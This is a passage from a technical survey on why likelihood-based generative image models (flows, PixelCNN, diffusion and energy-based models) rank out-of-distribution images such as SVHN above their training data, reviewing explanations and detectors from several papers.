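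p_z(z) = p_x(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|,

so the density falls where f stretches space and rises where f squeezes it.

The effect appears even in one dimension. Let x have density 2x between 0 and 1, and compare the points x = 0.1 and x = 0.9.

| Coordinate | Density at the first point | Density at the second point |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

All three rows describe the same data and the same two points. The second point is nine times as dense as the first in the first row, equally dense in the second, and less dense in the third. Equal densities can be produced by a general construction. Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution function, the probability of drawing a value below x, and use z = F(x) as the new coordinate. The slope of F at x is p(x), so the density of z is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere. The second row is the case F(x) = x².

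In more dimensions, applying the same step to each coordinate in turn, given the earlier ones, makes the data uniform on the unit cube. Every input then has the same density, so a likelihood threshold cannot separate any of them. The typicality test fails too, because −log p(x) is zero for every input and the entropy is also zero.

Le Lan and Dinh prove two stronger results. First, stretching a single coordinate can give every point any desired density, as long as the desired densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. Second, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The second result matters for models that map their data to a standard Gaussian, because we can know that the mapped data are Gaussian without knowing which inputs land in the dense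 regions.

Ordinary conventions for storing images can differ enough to affect how a density ranks them. The constructions are a weaker guide to what will happen in practice, since nobody stores photographs in a code designed to confuse a detector, and cameras, screens and researchers share a convention for pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh accept that people rarely tamper with inputs this way, but argue that pixel values already result from sensor design, image processing and downsampling, none of which anyone chose with outliers in mind. For example, image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, where the physical intensity of the light is roughly the stored value to the power 2.2. Compare an image whose stored values are all 0.2 with one whose values are all 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Converting both to light intensity raises the log density of the darker image relative to the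 brighter one by 1.2 × log 3 ≈ 1.32 nats per value, or about 4,050 nats over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10-sized image. That is larger than the average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow, which is about 2,290 nats.

Le Lan and Dinh's argument does not carry over directly to discrete data, where a model assigns probabilities instead of densities and relabelling the possible inputs does not change their probabilities. They acknowledge this, but point out that the choice of categories or rounding is similarly arbitrary. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values and still shows the reversal, so the choice of continuous coordinates cannot be the only cause. The entropy decomposition holds for both continuous and discrete data.

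### The best detector compares two densities

A change of coordinates divides two densities by the same factor at each point, so their ratio stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average of the logs of such ratios, so it doesn't change either. Entropy, the term that makes a likelihood detector rank outliers wrongly, does depend on the coordinates when the data are continuous.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is also the best detection score, because thresholding it catches the most outliers at any given rate of false alarms. Flagging a small region adds false alarms in proportion to p₀ and catches outliers in proportion to p₁, so a detector with a limited false-alarm rate should flag the regions where p₁ is largest relative to p₀.

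The ratio can be estimated without modeling either density. Duarte and colleagues describe a standard method in particle physics, which is to train a classifier to output the probability g(x) that an input x belongs to the second of two sets. Then g(x)/(1 − g(x)) is proportional to the ratio. This requires examples from both sets, and a detector usually has no examples of future outliers.

Thresholding p₀ alone amounts to treating p₁ as constant. Le Lan and Dinh point out that Bishop's original proposal had this interpretation, as a comparison with a uniform background. A few other outlier distributions give the same ranking, such as the Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2, but in general the ranking by p₀ is optimal only for uniform outliers. For images, a uniform distribution over pixel values produces static, which Glow rejected easily, but house numbers and blurred photographs are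 far from uniform.

This also explains why the coordinates matter. Outliers that are uniform in x are not uniform in x², so the choice of coordinates determines which outliers a likelihood detector detects best. In the extreme case where the coordinates make the data uniform, uniform outliers have the same distribution as the data, so no detector can tell them apart.

The two objectives therefore conflict in principle, but less than they may seem to, because the detector needs both p₀ and an assumption about the outliers. A perfect generative model would still be useful for detection because it would provide p₀, but someone would have to supply the assumption.

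Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every detector needs such an assumption. A detection score reduces each input to one number, so there are always other distributions that produce the same spread of scores from different inputs, and on those the detector does no better than guessing. Their example is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate of every sample in the second or fourth quadrant moves all the points into the first and third quadrants without changing their distances from the origin, so the distribution of log p(x) stays the same. Any score computed from log p(x), including the typicality score, therefore cannot detect the change.

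### Is the fault in the fit after all?

Although their theorem applies to every detector, Zhang and colleagues do not accept that the true density of CIFAR-10 is higher on SVHN's house numbers than on CIFAR-10's own images. They blame estimation error. The typical-set explanation requires SVHN images to lie inside the support of CIFAR-10, the set of images that distribution can produce, in a region of high density but tiny total probability. They find this implausible, since one would not expect to draw a house number from the source of CIFAR-10 even after infinitely many attempts. If the supports are disjoint, the CIFAR-10 density p₀ is exactly zero on every SVHN image, and a perfect model detects all of them.

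They also argue that overlapping supports would have odd consequences. No detector could separate in-distribution data from outliers without error, and a wrong model could detect outliers better than the correct one. If p₁ is positive everywhere and the integral of p₀/p₁ is finite, a model with density proportional to p₀/p₁ fits the data badly but ranks outliers optimally.

Their experiment shows this with trained networks. To have a true density they could evaluate, they treated a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and drew 40,000 samples from it. They then trained a second Glow on those samples for only 50 epochs. On fresh samples, the second model averaged 3.67 bits per dimension and the true one 3.45, yet the second was better at detecting CelebA faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Its misfit had raised the bits for both sets, but more for the faces. The improvement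 is small and concerns only one pair of datasets, but it directly shows that detection can improve while held-out likelihood gets worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports a looser relationship between likelihood and detection among RealNVP flows of various sizes trained on CelebA. The flows with the lowest test likelihoods detected CIFAR-10 poorly, but among the rest, a higher test likelihood did not reliably bring better detection.

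Zhang and colleagues also object to the typical set because other sets of the same size hold just as much probability. For example, if a string has 100 independent digits, each 1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise 0, typical strings have about 75 ones. The string of 100 ones is not typical, though it is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular string with 75 ones. Replacing one of those strings in the typical set with the all-ones string keeps the set the same size and raises its probability. The typical set's small size and high probability therefore don't by themselves justify calling the all-ones string an outlier. This objection is logically sound, but the test is still mostly justified in practice. Someone who receives 100 ones in a row has good reason to suspect a broken source, because broken sources often produce constant output. As the Neyman–Pearson lemma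 would suggest, that reason is an assumption about p₁.

Estimation error can explain the failure on SVHN only if models with excellent likelihoods and samples can still be so wrong about it. Zhang and colleagues show that the error can be tiny. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and the outliers are 10,000 other images. A model moves 1% of the probability from the genuine images to the outliers and spreads it evenly. Each outlier now has probability 10⁻⁶, and each genuine image has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every outlier outranks every genuine image. This lowers the held-out log-likelihood by 0.01 nats per image. With only 100 outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability has the same effect on the ranking and lowers the log-likelihood by 0.0001 nats, and the model would generate an outlier once in 10,000 samples. Neither held-out likelihood nor sample quality would reveal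 the problem. The usual reversals favor smooth images over textured ones, which fits this explanation if smooth images are few compared with textured ones. Zhang and colleagues consider that likely because many more pixel combinations make a texture than a smooth surface.

They also trained PixelCNN++ with an extra penalty that lowered the likelihood of known OOD images, and in-distribution likelihood could remain high. The same architecture can therefore represent a density that fits well without favouring those outliers, but ordinary training does not produce it. This is good evidence that the two objectives need not conflict for a known pair of data sets, though it is little evidence about outliers absent from training.

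Zhang and colleagues reply to the reparametrization argument that a point outside the data's support stays outside in any coordinates, so no change of coordinates can rank it above the data. Le Lan and Dinh dispute that the two data sets have disjoint supports. They note that adding the slightest Gaussian noise to either one makes its density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. Noise formally defeats the reply, but the overlap it creates can be so small that a perfect model of the noisy data would still reject the outlier. Suppose the closest image that CIFAR-10's source could produce differs from a given house number by 0.1 in a typical pixel value, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The log density is then lower at the house number than at an ordinary noisy CIFAR-10 image by roughly 3,072 × 0.1² / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 154,000 nats, less about 1,500 for the noise in the ordinary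 image.

By this reasoning, Glow's finite divergence of about 0.33 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is a sign of misfit. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that with disjoint supports and a perfect model, the divergence would be infinite and the average log-likelihood of the outliers would be negative infinity. They accept that model fit may be part of the problem, because real models don't behave this way.

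The assumption of disjoint supports is much less convincing for other outliers, such as blurred, foggy and low-contrast pictures. Cameras do produce these, so the true source of CIFAR-10 may well include some, and an exact density could favour them. Disjoint supports also cannot explain the ordering within one data set. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images, which come from the training distribution, by estimated density under many independently trained networks. The highest-ranked images tended to have smooth backgrounds and few fine details. The networks might share an error that favours simple images, or the true density might favour them, and the ranking alone is not enough to determine which.

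Disjoint supports do not guarantee that a detector can learn to tell two distributions apart. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no algorithm can learn to do so for every pair of disjoint distributions from a finite training sample, even if the sample size may depend on the distribution. Two disjoint sets can be so finely interleaved that any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many boundaries. Learning becomes possible if the supports are a fixed distance apart, or if they are disjoint and one of the two densities is sufficiently smooth. An exact density would detect these outliers perfectly, but whether training can approach that density depends on other properties of the data.

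### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree with Zhang and colleagues that CIFAR-10 and SVHN probably do not overlap. They argue that a model can give SVHN's house numbers a high density without ever generating one because probability is density times volume, and the volume can be close to zero if the outliers lie near a surface of low dimension.

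They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The first represents the training data and holds almost all the probability. It is shaped like a thin sheet, with width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε in the third. The second represents simpler outliers and holds a tiny share δ of the probability. It is shaped like a needle, with width σ in one direction and ε in the other two. At their centres, the needle's density is about δσ/ε times the sheet's. With σ = 1, ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the ratio is about 1,000, although only one sample in a million comes from the needle.

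The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which one can move from it without leaving the high-density region. It is two on the sheet and one on the needle. Each direction lost divides the volume by σ/ε, so a region can have a very high density while holding almost no probability. The example also explains why the reversal is one-way. If the outliers had a higher intrinsic dimension than the data, a high density around them would require a large share of the probability, and the model would then generate them.

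The detector built on this idea accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. There is little probability near an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. For a normalizing flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension by taking the matrix of derivatives of the generated image with respect to z and counting the singular values above a cutoff. The singular values measure how far the flow stretches each direction. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the input many times and compute the gradient of the log density at each noisy copy. These gradients point back towards the surface, so the dimension of the surface is the total number of dimensions minus the number of independent directions among the gradients.

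With a fixed cutoff, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was at most 0.74. It rose to 0.936 when Kamkari and colleagues adjusted the cutoff until the average estimate on training images matched that of a standard method. This adjustment needs no outliers. The table compares likelihood alone with the two-threshold detector for the same trained models.

| Training set | OOD set | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both thresholds |
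|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The models are unchanged, so their samples are as good as before, and the models already contained the information needed to reject house numbers. Models trained on CIFAR-10 still have difficulty detecting faces as outliers. A normalized autoencoder, an energy-based model designed for detection with some loss of sample quality, reached 0.887 on this pair of datasets.

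The reported figures somewhat overstate the performance to expect when both thresholds must be fixed in advance. Many pairs of thresholds give the same rate of false alarms, and Kamkari and colleagues compute the AUROC from the best pair at each rate, which can be found only by using the outliers. This AUROC also can never be lower than that of likelihood alone, because one can always set the dimension threshold so low that it has no effect.

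The detector's success also does not show that geometry is a better explanation than entropy. Simple images have both low intrinsic dimension and low entropy, and Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that the two accounts partly agree. They also tested a detector that corrects the flow's likelihood using the size of the compressed image file, a cruder measure of simplicity. It reached an AUROC of 0.939 on MNIST and 0.835 on SVHN. But in the direction where likelihood already worked, the correction lowered the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.771, while their own two-threshold detector kept it at 0.987.

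Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues do not attribute the wrong rankings to poor fit. They trained flows and diffusion models on many image sets and computed the likelihoods of the models' own samples. These were almost always lower than those of the OOD images, even for models trained on MNIST, which correctly rank real MNIST images above OOD images. They take this as evidence that poor fit is not the cause, because a model fits its own samples by construction and likelihood still cannot separate the outliers from them.

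The finding supports both sides. A model that matched its training data perfectly would give its samples and the held-out images the same distribution of likelihoods. These models clearly do not, so they misfit their data, as Zhang and colleagues maintain. The same mismatch may be why Nalisnick and colleagues got markedly better results when they estimated the entropy from training images instead of the model's samples. But each model is also the exact density of its own samples, and the reversal occurs for those samples too, with no estimation error. An exact density can therefore rank realistic outliers wrongly. Nobody can evaluate the true density of photographs, so we don't know whether it also ranks house numbers wrongly.

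## What maximum likelihood training teaches a model about images

Maximum likelihood training gives equal credit for every bit saved in encoding the training images, whatever that bit describes. Most of the bits in a photograph describe texture and small differences between neighbouring pixels. A model can therefore gain a lot of likelihood without learning what distinguishes a dog from a house number.

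*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) argues that the likelihood objective has only a limited influence on detection, and that the model's inductive biases, meaning the preferences that come from its architecture and training procedure, matter more.

### The budget of bits

The small Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained needs about 10,600 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 image. Identifying which of the ten classes the image belongs to takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. An image's semantic content includes more than its class, but an anonymous NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Kirichenko's paper estimated it at perhaps 20 bits, compared with 20,000 for the pixel values. On those estimates, a difference of one part in a thousand in local image statistics is enough to mask the semantic signal.

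Suppose a model describes texture perfectly but treats about a million kinds of content as equally likely, although its training images show only one of them. It then needs about 20 more bits than the ideal to encode each training image, because 20 bits can distinguish about a million possibilities. The excess is 0.0065 bits per dimension, which is too small to notice. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, report that their results vary by about 0.02 bits per dimension between random seeds, or 61 bits per image. The error would be obvious in the model's samples, since only one in a million would show the right content.

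The example understates how much content affects likelihood, because content also helps to predict pixels. A model that recognises half a face can predict where the other eye is. But the example still shows that a model can ignore content altogether and lose little likelihood.

Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that a model's training likelihood does not limit the density it assigns to outliers. Given any model with a bounded density, one can keep its density inside tiny balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half the probability, and move the rest into tiny balls around a chosen set of outliers. The new model has the same training likelihood, and the outliers can have any density. This particular change would be easy to detect with held-out images, since any that fall outside the balls have zero density. A smaller shift would be much harder to detect, and in the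 earlier example with a million images, moving 1% of the probability was enough to reverse the ranking.

### How a coupling layer gains likelihood

Many densities fit the training data about equally well, so the architecture helps decide which one training finds. RealNVP and Glow both rely on coupling layers. A coupling layer splits the image into two parts according to a fixed pattern called a mask. It leaves the first part, a, unchanged and transforms each value of the second part, b:

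b′ = (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)).

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from a alone. The layer's volume term is the sum of the scales s, so large scales raise the likelihood. But a large scale also pushes b′ away from zero, where the Gaussian density is highest, unless b + t(a) is close to zero. To use large scales while keeping b′ near zero, the network has to make −t(a) a close prediction of b.

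For a single value with a typical prediction error e, the expected log-likelihood is s − ½e²·exp(2s) plus a constant. It is largest when exp(s) = 1/e, and its value there is −log e plus another constant. Halving the prediction error therefore adds log 2 nats, or one bit. If we treat one layer as the whole flow, the gap of 1.07 bits per dimension between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow corresponds to prediction errors about half as large on SVHN.

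Pixels are easiest to predict from their neighbours. The usual mask is a checkerboard, so the network predicts the black squares from the white ones, and every black square has white squares on all sides. RealNVP and Glow also split an image into several coarser copies, each made of every second pixel, and predict some copies from the others, which also amounts to predicting pixels from their neighbours.

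Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP with two coupling layers on Fashion-MNIST and plotted the scale s and shift t for individual images. The network predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits as easily as those of clothes, although it had not been trained on digits. The scales were largest in the background and in big patches of one colour, where the network only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black. This explains why flat images get such high likelihoods. The first layers of a larger RealNVP trained on ImageNet treated CelebA faces the same way. The NeurIPS reviewer points out that PNG works similarly, predicting each pixel from its neighbours above and to the left and storing only the difference.

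A flow can still make good predictions without neighbouring pixels. In another experiment, the masks alternately covered the top and bottom halves of the image, so each layer had to predict one half from the other. In a three-layer flow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the first layer predicted the bottom half poorly and hardly changed it. The second and third layers reconstructed their halves almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained only on clothes cannot predict the top of a digit from its bottom, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. They call this co-adaptation and suspect, but have not shown, that it also happens with ordinary masks.

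### Does the flow learn content at all?

Kirichenko and colleagues displayed a flow's code z for an image as a picture and could recognise the original's edges in it. The edges became clear when they averaged z over 40 copies of the image, each with different random noise added to the pixels. They conclude that flows directly encode an image's visual appearance rather than its semantic content.

The NeurIPS reviewer disputed this, arguing that z could show visible edges and still hold semantic information, perhaps spread over many coordinates. Plots of the first two or three layers reveal little about a deep flow, because the first layers of image classifiers also detect edges, and those networks still recognise objects. The reviewer added that these flows generate faces when trained on faces and clothes when trained on clothes, which they could not do if they had learned only local statistics.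 The reviewer suggested measuring how far away a pixel can be and still affect a given coordinate of z. Kirichenko and colleagues then did so for a RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST. Most coordinates depended only on nearby pixels, while those along the edges of the garment depended weakly on more distant ones.

Another of their experiments supports both sides. They computed z for house numbers and CIFAR-10 images under a RealNVP trained on CelebA, replaced the part of z belonging to a 10×10 square in the centre with random values, and converted the result back to an image. Everything outside the square stayed almost unchanged, which confirms that z has the same spatial layout as the image. Inside the square, the flow produced a face that partly matched the surroundings. So this flow has learned something about faces, although it assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than faces.

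In the published version of their paper, Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that flows often produce samples with the right content, but they leave open how. The reviewer's explanation seems the most plausible. It holds that the flow learns some semantics, but these contribute too few bits to the likelihood to affect how it ranks images. If so, the model may already contain the information needed for detection, and a detector has to separate it from the rest of the likelihood.

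### Changing the masks and narrowing the network

If local prediction causes the reversal, making it harder should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with three masks in RealNVP flows of the same size. The checkerboard mask gave the usual reversals, with higher likelihoods for MNIST than Fashion-MNIST and for SVHN than CelebA. The mask covering half the image narrowed these gaps but did not close them. The cycle-mask divides the image into quadrants and predicts each from the previous one. Information about a quadrant therefore has to pass through several layers before it can help predict that same quadrant, which makes co-adaptation harder. With this mask, Fashion-MNIST had a higher average likelihood than MNIST, but CelebA's was still slightly lower than SVHN's.

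They also restored a standard mask and put a bottleneck in the middle of each network that computes s and t, which reduces the network's signal to l numbers. With a small l, the network cannot copy its input to its output. For Fashion-MNIST, a bottleneck of 100 was enough to give the clothes higher likelihoods than the digits, and 50 or 10 separated them much more clearly. For CelebA, bottlenecks of 150, 80 and 30 improved the ranking, but SVHN still had slightly higher likelihoods.

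It is harder to establish how much this lowered likelihood, because Kirichenko and colleagues show histograms and report no averages. They write that, as the bottleneck narrows, the likelihood of digits falls while that of clothes stays the same. If so, narrowing it from 100 to 10 improved detection without making clothes less likely. The comparison with the ordinary flow looks less favourable. The marked scale on the ordinary flow's histogram runs from −3,000 to −750, while the scales for the bottlenecked flows run from −12,000 to −3,000. Much of that shift comes from the digits, so it does not show how far the likelihood of clothes fell, and another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the bottleneck also lowers the likelihood of the training data. For the flows trained on CelebA, the marked scale runs from −15,000 to −6,000 with the checkerboard and from −18,000 to −9,000 with the cycle-mask,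 which suggests that likelihoods fell for faces as well as house numbers.

Preventing a network from using neighbouring pixels would plausibly worsen its fit, because ordinary training relies on those pixels for their predictive value. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the properties that let flows generate high-fidelity images can harm detection. They show samples from the modified flows but don't measure sample quality or held-out likelihood precisely enough to determine how much fit is lost for a given improvement in detection. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence of a trade-off in flows.

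Like the PixelCNN++ in the last section, RealNVP can learn to reject known outliers. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained it to maximise the likelihood of one data set while lowering that of another, it separated every pair they tried. But this did not generalise to other outliers. The CIFAR-10 flow trained against CelebA still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10, and the one trained against SVHN still gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

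### Flows trained on classifier features

Training a flow on features instead of pixels also stops it from exploiting correlations between neighbouring pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the 1,792 features it produced for each image. The table compares the AUROC of this model's likelihood with that of RealNVP flows trained on the images themselves.

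| Training set | OOD set | Pixels | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so lower dimension can hardly explain such a large change. The training objective is the same in both columns, but the flow uses its bits to encode different information. As one NeurIPS reviewer objected, though, the classifier had already learned that information from labelled images, and the hard problem is to learn it without labels. The result therefore shows that maximum likelihood can work for detection once something else has removed the local detail.

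Kim and Yoon provide a more extreme demonstration. Their method uses a pretrained network to measure how closely a test image resembles the training images, adds more noise the less it resembles them, and then computes the noisy image's likelihood under a flow as usual. In one variant, they gave the flow only the noise, and detection remained about as good. The flow in this variant can only measure how strong the noise is, and that strength depends on the pretrained network's judgement of the image.

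### What natural images have in common

Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues, working at the same time as Kirichenko, argue that the reversal occurs because convolutional networks learn much the same low-level features from any set of natural images, and these features dominate the likelihood. A model trained on CIFAR-10 has mostly learned how natural images look up close, and house numbers look similar at that scale. This explanation doesn't rely on coupling layers, so it applies equally to PixelCNN, which has none but shows the same reversal.

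As part of their evidence, they compared models trained on small patches with models trained on whole images, whose likelihoods should agree if local features dominate. They then trained a second model of the same kind on 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of photographs, and subtracted its log-likelihood from the first model's to cancel what all images share. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this gave an AUROC of 0.939 with Glow and 0.944 with PixelCNN.

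Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh tested the idea more directly by building a model that can learn only local features. Their full model is an ordinary PixelCNN, and their local model is a PixelCNN that predicts each pixel using only the earlier pixels within a distance h, the horizon. With h = 3, it uses 24 pixels, made up of three rows of seven above and three pixels to the left. The first layer of the network covers this window, and all later layers process each position separately, so the window never grows. Samples from the local model have plausible texture but show nothing recognisable.

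The table gives the bits per dimension of both models, with h = 3. KMNIST is a set of handwritten Japanese characters.

| Training set | Test set | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 2.48 | 2.44 |

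On CIFAR-10, everything the full model learned from beyond the 24-pixel window saves 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image. That is far more than the reviewer's 20 bits, but only 4% of the total. The share is also about 4% on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, this additional knowledge saves nothing, and on digits it makes the prediction slightly worse. The local model already assigns SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, by 1.12 bits per dimension, and the full model narrows the gap to 0.99.

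As the horizon h widened from 2 to 5, the local model trained on Fashion-MNIST improved from 2.93 to 2.88 bits per dimension on that dataset and worsened from 1.48 to 1.51 on MNIST. Better fit and better separation went together in this case, but the gap between the datasets shrank by only 0.08 bits per dimension, to 1.37.

### Dividing out the local part

If the full model is the product of a local part and a non-local part, up to a constant, dividing the full likelihood by the local one leaves the non-local part. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh use this ratio for detection. With higher values meaning more suspicious, the detection score is

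log p_local(x) − log p_full(x).

In the table, the full model beats the local one by about 400 bits on an average CIFAR-10 image and by 61 bits on a CelebA face, but the two tie on an SVHN house number. The local detail that gave SVHN its advantage cancels out in the ratio of the two likelihoods. The next table compares the AUROC of this ratio with that of the full model's likelihood. It includes Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets.

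| Training set | OOD set | Full likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.113 | 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.602 | 0.949 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.074 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.361 | 1.000 |

Neither model was trained on outliers or additional images. The full model is unchanged, so its samples and held-out likelihood are as good as before. In terms of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the local model provides the missing assumption about the outliers, which is that they have the texture of the training images but lack their larger structure. The horizon has to be short, because if it covers the whole image, the local model becomes the full model and the ratio is the same for every input.

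The ratio isolates long-range structure, which need not be semantic. For example, a gradual change in lighting across a picture is also long-range. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh left out CIFAR-100, saying that it shares classes with CIFAR-10, so their tests do not include the case where the texture is nearly identical and only the content differs.

Telling the standard dataset pairs apart does not require any knowledge of image content. Wang and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts each pixel value from earlier ones, then checked whether its prediction errors on a test image were correlated. The errors should be uncorrelated for images like the training data and tend to be correlated for other images. This test detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.95 when the training data was CIFAR-10 and 0.99 when it was CelebA, but it reached only 0.67 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA. Since the linear model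 does not represent faces or digits, a high AUROC against SVHN is weak evidence that a detector has learned what images show. The result also means that local statistics contain enough information to detect SVHN's house numbers, and that the likelihood makes poor use of this information.

### Good compression of foreign images

Likelihood reversal is a problem for detection but useful for compression. With arithmetic coding, a model can store an image losslessly in −log₂ p(x) bits, give or take two. Someone who compresses images usually does not know where they will come from. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh point out that a compressor should therefore give high probability to images unlike its training data, whereas a detector should give them low probability.

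They turned their local model into a compressor, NeLLoC, which takes up 2.75 megabytes. The table gives its bits per dimension after training on CIFAR-10 and after training on ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels, alongside those of PNG and FLIF, two general-purpose image formats.

| Test set | PNG | FLIF | NeLLoC, trained on CIFAR-10 | NeLLoC, trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.87 | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.51 |
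| ImageNet, 32×32 | 6.58 | 4.52 | 4.02 | 3.82 |
| SVHN | 5.68 | 2.93 | 2.13 | 2.21 |
| CelebA | 6.62 | 4.44 | 3.35 | 3.43 |

A model trained on one of the two photograph collections and tested on the other needs only 0.20 to 0.26 more bits per dimension than a model trained on the test collection. Both versions also need fewer bits than either standard format on house numbers and faces, which were absent from their training data. The model has fitted the statistics that natural images share, which is also why a detector based on its likelihood fails.

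Models that fit their training distribution about equally well can assign very different likelihoods to images from other datasets. When trained on CIFAR-10, HiLLoC, a compressor built on a variational autoencoder, and L3C, built on a multi-scale autoencoder, reach 3.32 and 3.39 bits per dimension on that dataset, close to NeLLoC's 3.25. On the small ImageNet images they need 4.89 and 4.97 bits, against 4.02 for NeLLoC. L3C needs 3.17 bits on SVHN, so its average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is only 0.22 bits, compared with 1.12 for NeLLoC. Held-out likelihood on the training distribution therefore does not determine the size of the reversal.

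A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would probably compress house numbers poorly, since fitting CIFAR-10 does not require short codes for them. The conflict that Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh describe is thus between detection and compressing images of every kind. Fitting the training distribution itself involves both the local part of the model, which helps with almost any photograph, and the non-local part, which saves bits mainly on the training distribution and makes outliers easier to detect. Maximum likelihood rewards both, but about 96% of the code length remains after the non-local part's savings, and the differences between data sets in that remainder determine the ranking.

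## Why an energy function can give good samples and still misjudge outliers

The partition function Z of an energy-based model is intractable, so training uses samples to estimate its effect. The estimate can be good enough for the model to generate realistic images and still leave large errors in the energies that an outlier detector compares.

### Training with Langevin samples

Let θ stand for the parameters of the network. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, the difficult part of the gradient is that of log Z. Differentiating the integral that defines Z gives

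∂ log Z/∂θ = −(1/Z) ∫ (∂E/∂θ) exp(−E(x)) dx.

The factor exp(−E(x))/Z is the model's own density, so the right-hand side is minus the average of ∂E/∂θ over samples from the model. Training uses negative samples to estimate this average, and each update compares it with the average of ∂E/∂θ over the training data. Once the negative samples have the same distribution as the data, the two averages cancel and the parameters stop changing. This happens even if a faulty sampler produces negative samples that match the data but do not follow the model's density, regardless of the energy function at that point.

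The usual sampler is Langevin sampling, which moves a point x to

x′ = x − (σ²/2)∇E(x) + σε,

where σ is the step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. For a standard Gaussian, whose energy is x²/2, a step with σ = 0.1 pulls a point at x = 3 towards the centre by 0.015 and pushes it in a random direction by about 0.1. The pull is weak but consistent, so it prevails over many steps. With small steps and enough time, the points follow the model's density. An extra rule that accepts or rejects each step can remove the error that comes from larger steps.

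Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so long chains are expensive. Kim and Ye (2022), in *Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models*, note that a conventional run can need thousands of steps, while the common recipe for deep energy-based models uses 100 or fewer per training update. With so few steps, the result depends heavily on where the chains start. Zhang, Tan and Ou (2023), in *Persistently Trained, Diffusion-assisted Energy-based Models*, compare the main options:

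- Noise starts begin every chain at a random image and run it for a fixed number of steps.
- Data starts begin each chain at a training image. This is the method known as contrastive divergence.
- Persistent training keeps the end points of earlier chains in a buffer and continues from them at the next update. If the network changes slowly, these short runs add up to one very long chain.
- Hybrid starts mostly continue old chains but begin a few, typically 5%, from noise.

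Some methods also train a second network to propose starting points.

### Correct slopes, wrong values

A Langevin step uses the gradient of E with respect to x and never the value of E itself. Suppose the data form two clusters with nothing between them. The first has density q₁ and holds a share π of the data, and the second has density q₂ and holds the rest. Now take the energy function

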